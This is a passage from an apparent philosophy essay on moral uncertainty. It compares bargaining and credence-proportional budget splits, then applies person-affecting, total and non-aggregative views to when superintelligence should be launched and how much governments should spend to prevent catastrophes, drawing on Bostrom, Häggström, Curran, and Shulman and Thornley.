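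Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the Nash formula treats lotteries. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to give his charitable budget to poverty or animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. The Nash formula can recommend a split even when every dollar does as much good as the last, and MEC generally cannot. But the formula rates a 60–40 split exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of sending everything to one cause and a 40% chance of sending it all to the other. This is because it averages each theory's score over the possible results before multiplying the gains.

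Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin to decide where all the money goes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the reply that if thousands of donors tossed such coins, the total would be split anyway. They think this reply answers a question about coordinating many donors, and that the question of what one uncertain person should do comes first.

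The 2019 draft tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC because of the problem of small worlds and the indifference to lotteries. The 2024 text drops this ranking. In the wording Kaczmarek and colleagues quote from it, bargaining is "not obviously superior" to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### Dividing the budget by credence

A simpler approach gives each theory a share of the money equal to one's credence in it. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) applies this to a person with 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which prioritizes preventing existential risks such as unsafe AI, and 40% in a person-affecting view that prioritizes global poverty. Each theory's representative controls a share of the budget and has nothing to gain from a trade, so 60% goes to existential risk and 40% to poverty. Under MEC, everything would go to existential risk. Proportional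 division also means that anyone with some credence in a theory that prioritizes the long-term future should spend something on it.

Large donors already do something similar. Kaczmarek and colleagues point to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It called its practice of backing several moral and factual outlooks "worldview diversification".

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* shows that Nash bargaining does not reliably produce such a split. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the health theory is averse to risk and the other is not, bargaining from a random-dictator starting point can give health only half the money, because its representative will accept less than 60% to avoid the chance of getting nothing. It's hard to see why a theory's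 aversion to risk should reduce its share of the budget when no gamble need take place.

Lloyd therefore starts from ownership. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's money and working time, and can spend it or trade it. In one example, there are two equally credible theories and two rounds of spending, with 100 units to spend in each round. Both theories score 750 if each representative spends half of every round's units on their own favourite option, and 1,100 if one representative controls the whole first round and the other controls the whole second round. Lloyd also replaces the Nash formula with a rule that uses only each theory's ranking of the possible deals, so the bargaining can include theories that have no consistent numerical scores for gambles.

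Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash formula but make the proportional split the disagreement point, so the representatives depart from it only when both do better. In their example, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should fund contraception. If she split the money evenly between the two, the effects would cancel out and score 0 on both theories. Giving everything to malaria prevention scores 3 on both, so the representatives agree to that.

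This is a more natural starting point than the worst outcome on every theory, though the proportional split is justified only by the assumption about ownership, not by the bargaining. Total utilitarianism can also still profit from the threat to kill. Suppose Jenny has 1% credence in total utilitarianism and gives its representative 1% of her budget and a 1% chance of deciding whether she kills. The representative can sell that chance to common sense's representative for more money. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the credences out of the Nash formula because they have already set the starting shares. On that version, extinction risk gets about 10.5% of the budget, roughly midway between the earlier results of 1.2% and 20%.

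Indivisible choices are harder. In their version of the trolley problem, a person has 10% credence that they should push a man, George, in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that doing so would violate his rights. No deal is possible, so a lottery would give a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the lottery's most probable outcome, which spares George. But when two theories can't reach a deal, this means following the one with more credence, however little is at stake according to it, and that was the original objection to My Favourite Theory.

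Plant also objects that because each representative is certain of one theory, none has any reason to study moral philosophy except to win a larger share of the budget. But someone who controls a large budget and is unsure whether future people count seems to have an excellent reason to learn more before spending it.

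## Case 3: when to launch superintelligence

In the first two cases, a person-affecting view favoured spending money on people in need now rather than on reducing extinction risk. The same view can favour accepting a larger risk of extinction in the decision about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Everyone now alive will die without an enormous advance in medicine, which superintelligence might provide.

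In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out which launch date would be best for people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone at once, their remaining life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence would raise the remaining years to only 60, the threshold is 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

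The 97% threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. With the 3% yearly discount rate that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the threshold for the same choice falls to about 44%.

### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the life expectancy of an existing person if the launch happens after t years is:

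E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and p(t) is the risk that a launch at time t kills everyone. The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years.

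Waiting another year lowers the risk for those who survive the year, but 1 person in 40 dies during it. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to several rates of progress. A yearly cut of 5% lowers a 20% risk to 19% after one year.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
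|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The longest waits before launch are justified when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme. Very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

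Discounting usually delays the launch, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a success would add. With a starting risk of 50% and a yearly cut of 5%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9 years to 15. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait drops to just under 6 years, because delay postpones something better. But however good life after the launch would be, waiting is still worthwhile in this example if the risk is above 52%, because the improved chance of success from another year of safety work outweighs the loss from deaths and discounting.

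Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the one before, which makes them more cautious. In another version, safety work speeds up once developers have a system they can test directly. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off tends to make the best date earlier. Assuming that life beyond about 70 adds little would make it later, but Bostrom thinks this assumption confuses old age with the frailty that now comes with it.

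He does not present this as an all-things-considered view. He leaves the interests of possible future people to later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause, for example, might move development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. The paper is best read as the case that one group of delegates would make in the moral parliament.

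### When the theories want different dates

An invented example, not from Bostrom's paper, shows how that caucus could conflict with the total view. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Launching now gives an existing person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years in expectation. At a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 22% of existing people would die during the delay, so waiting gives only about 990 years. A view that counts only existing people therefore favours launching now.

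On the total view, waiting is better because it raises the chance that later generations exist from 80% to 90%. If those generations would contain 10 trillion people, the increase is worth a trillion lives in expectation. The loss from a ten-year delay is small in comparison, as Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste*.

A person-affecting view may thus favour a faster launch, not just less concern about AI. Under MEC, the total view still outweighs it, even at low credence. Waiting deprives eight billion people of 130 years each, or about a trillion years of life in total. If the trillion extra future people live for 70 years each, they gain 70 trillion years, so a credence of about 1.5% in the total view is enough to favour the delay.

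The result in this example depends on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average life expectancy but exaggerates how many people will die soon, since most people now alive are decades from death. Bostrom mentions that 170,000 people die every day, or about 8% of the world's population over ten years. With that figure, waiting gives about 1,170 years and is better than launching now even for existing people. The views still conflict if the delay would cut the risk only to 15%, because waiting then gives about 1,110 years, fewer than launching now. The constant death rate probably makes the waits in the table too short, and a person-affecting case for haste works only if safety progress is fairly slow.

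### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper for considering only the wellbeing of people alive today. Many of those people want humanity to continue after them, and Häggström says he is one of them. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but only for relatives who are already alive. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'.

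Counting only lost years of life leaves a serious gap, even within a person-affecting view. If frustrating people's deepest wishes is bad for them, then human extinction harms existing people in a way that those lost years do not capture. How much this changes the best launch date depends on how strongly people care about humanity's survival.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. In the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company or government launching superintelligence would decide for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse.

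His harshest charge is that Bostrom's narrow focus works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. This is only partly fair. Philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom states his assumptions openly. But he also writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting", a line that is easy to quote without those assumptions.

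Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies then scores the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants, though most people would also find the second plan monstrous.

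Choosing the survivors by lottery would address the objection that the second plan unfairly sacrifices some people for others, because each person would then face exactly the same prospects under both plans. The outcomes would still differ, since everyone shares the same fate under the first plan, while under the second, billions of people are sure to die so that others can live longer.

### Judging claims by prospects or by outcomes

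The same distinction matters for non-aggregative views, which compare individuals' claims one at a time. On an ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an option improves that person's prospects. On an ex post view, claims depend on the possible outcomes. Whoever would otherwise die has a claim, even if nobody yet knows who that is, and the claim is discounted by how likely the option is to prevent that death.

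Suppose a project would cut everyone's risk of death by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation among eight billion people. The same money could instead save one person who will otherwise certainly die. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth about 21 minutes of expected life. Each of the eight billion therefore has an ex ante claim to 21 minutes, while the one person has a claim to 40 years. If small claims cannot add up to outweigh a large one, the money should go to the one person.

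Ex post, the answer depends on whether the risks are independent. If eight billion people each face an independent risk, the project is almost certain to save roughly 8,000 of them, each with a claim as strong as the one person's. If the risk is of human extinction, the project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Each person's claim to be saved from death is then discounted to a millionth of its strength.

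Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, uses this point against the case for AI safety. In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but there is no possible outcome in which it saves 50 people. It almost certainly saves nobody, so Arthur can't justify letting the ten die by pointing to others who would have died in their place. Curran concludes that he must fund the treatment, whether one judges the claims ex ante or ex post.

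Many philosophers who doubt aggregation allow some of it. They would let several people's claims to be spared paralysis outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, but would not count headaches at all. Curran argues that tiny risks of death, like headaches, don't count against a claim to be saved from death. She proposes that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if a person could permissibly let someone else suffer the greater harm to avoid suffering the smaller one themselves. A passer-by who sees a child choking across the road must cross to help, despite a very small risk of being hit by a car. By the same test, nobody could permissibly let Arthur's patients die to avoid a one-in-two-million risk to themselves.

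The argument is strong against a donor whose money barely changes the risk. It is much weaker against a government that could cut everyone's risk of death from 20% to 10%. A person may surely refuse to take on a 10% risk of death to save a stranger, so each person's claim to that reduction would pass Curran's test, and billions of these claims could then count together.

Ex ante non-aggregation can favour launching sooner. In the invented example, a patient who will die within months has an 80% chance of survival if the launch happens now and almost none if it happens in ten years. Launching now rather than waiting denies a healthy young person only a ten-percentage-point improvement in their odds of survival. The patient's claim is far stronger than any one young person's, and because the view compares claims one by one, the number of young people makes no difference. But non-aggregative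 views often strictly limit what people may do to one another. Launching exposes billions of people to a deadly risk without their consent, whereas waiting lets a disease take its course, so such a view might still forbid the launch.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, a later version of her argument, Curran (2025) clarifies that she is criticizing appeals to beneficence, the duty to do good for others, and not any self-interested reasons people have to guard against catastrophe. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that future people have the same claims as people alive now. But each future person's claim is weak because what any one of us does can barely improve that person's prospects, so adding trillions of such claims changes nothing.

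In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for prioritizing the far future holds under different views about aggregation. They argue that when enough is at stake, the permissions and constraints that normally limit the duty to do good become insignificant by comparison. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen traces the conflict to this principle. On Heikkinen's reading, Greaves and MacAskill also seem to regard non-aggregative views of what people ought to do as clearly mistaken.

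The appeal to stakes will not persuade anyone who holds non-aggregative views. The stakes are enormous only because Greaves and MacAskill add up a vast number of small improvements in people's prospects, and people who hold these views dispute that such a sum can override a dying person's claim. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against non-aggregative views directly than to try to accommodate them.

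Curran concedes that her reasoning would plausibly count against a good deal of protection from natural disasters, which few people would want to give up. Yet if we drop the ban on aggregation, it might be right to let a train run over an unconscious man because stopping it would make enough passengers late. She suggests that there may be no moral theory that requires us to save the man and also permits work against catastrophic risks.

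### What present people's interests can justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for reducing AI risk without relying on future generations or astronomical numbers. They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it puts the risk at 17% or more over a century and about 1.85% over a decade. An American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

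Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and, they think, reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
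- The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The programme therefore passes the test even if nobody else counts. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

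The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend mainly as a low bar. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would receive perhaps $10 billion, which makes the AI part easier to justify. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending for the sake of living Americans if it cuts the decade's risk by about 1 in 50,000.

An ex ante non-aggregationist can accept the programme even though cost-benefit analysis adds up small benefits to many people, because here the people who pay are largely the people who benefit. The programme costs about $1,200 per American and gives each of them a reduction in risk worth about $1,960, which the non-aggregationist can accept as a good bargain for each person. The objection to aggregation returns if the same money could save particular people from certain death.

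Shulman and Thornley's argument would not justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They count this as an advantage, because voters would never accept such sacrifices. The argument also would not justify spending on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, since these do little for most people now alive. Governments could still fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Shulman and Thornley expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the overwhelming importance of future generations, because the most effective measures would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway.

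Their calculation supports spending on safety but does not determine when to launch superintelligence. It omits the lives that superintelligence might save, and they acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures. Safety work that requires no delay avoids that loss. In Bostrom's model, each percentage point reduction in risk at launch adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive at the time, so even someone who gives no weight to future people has a strong reason to fund safety work.
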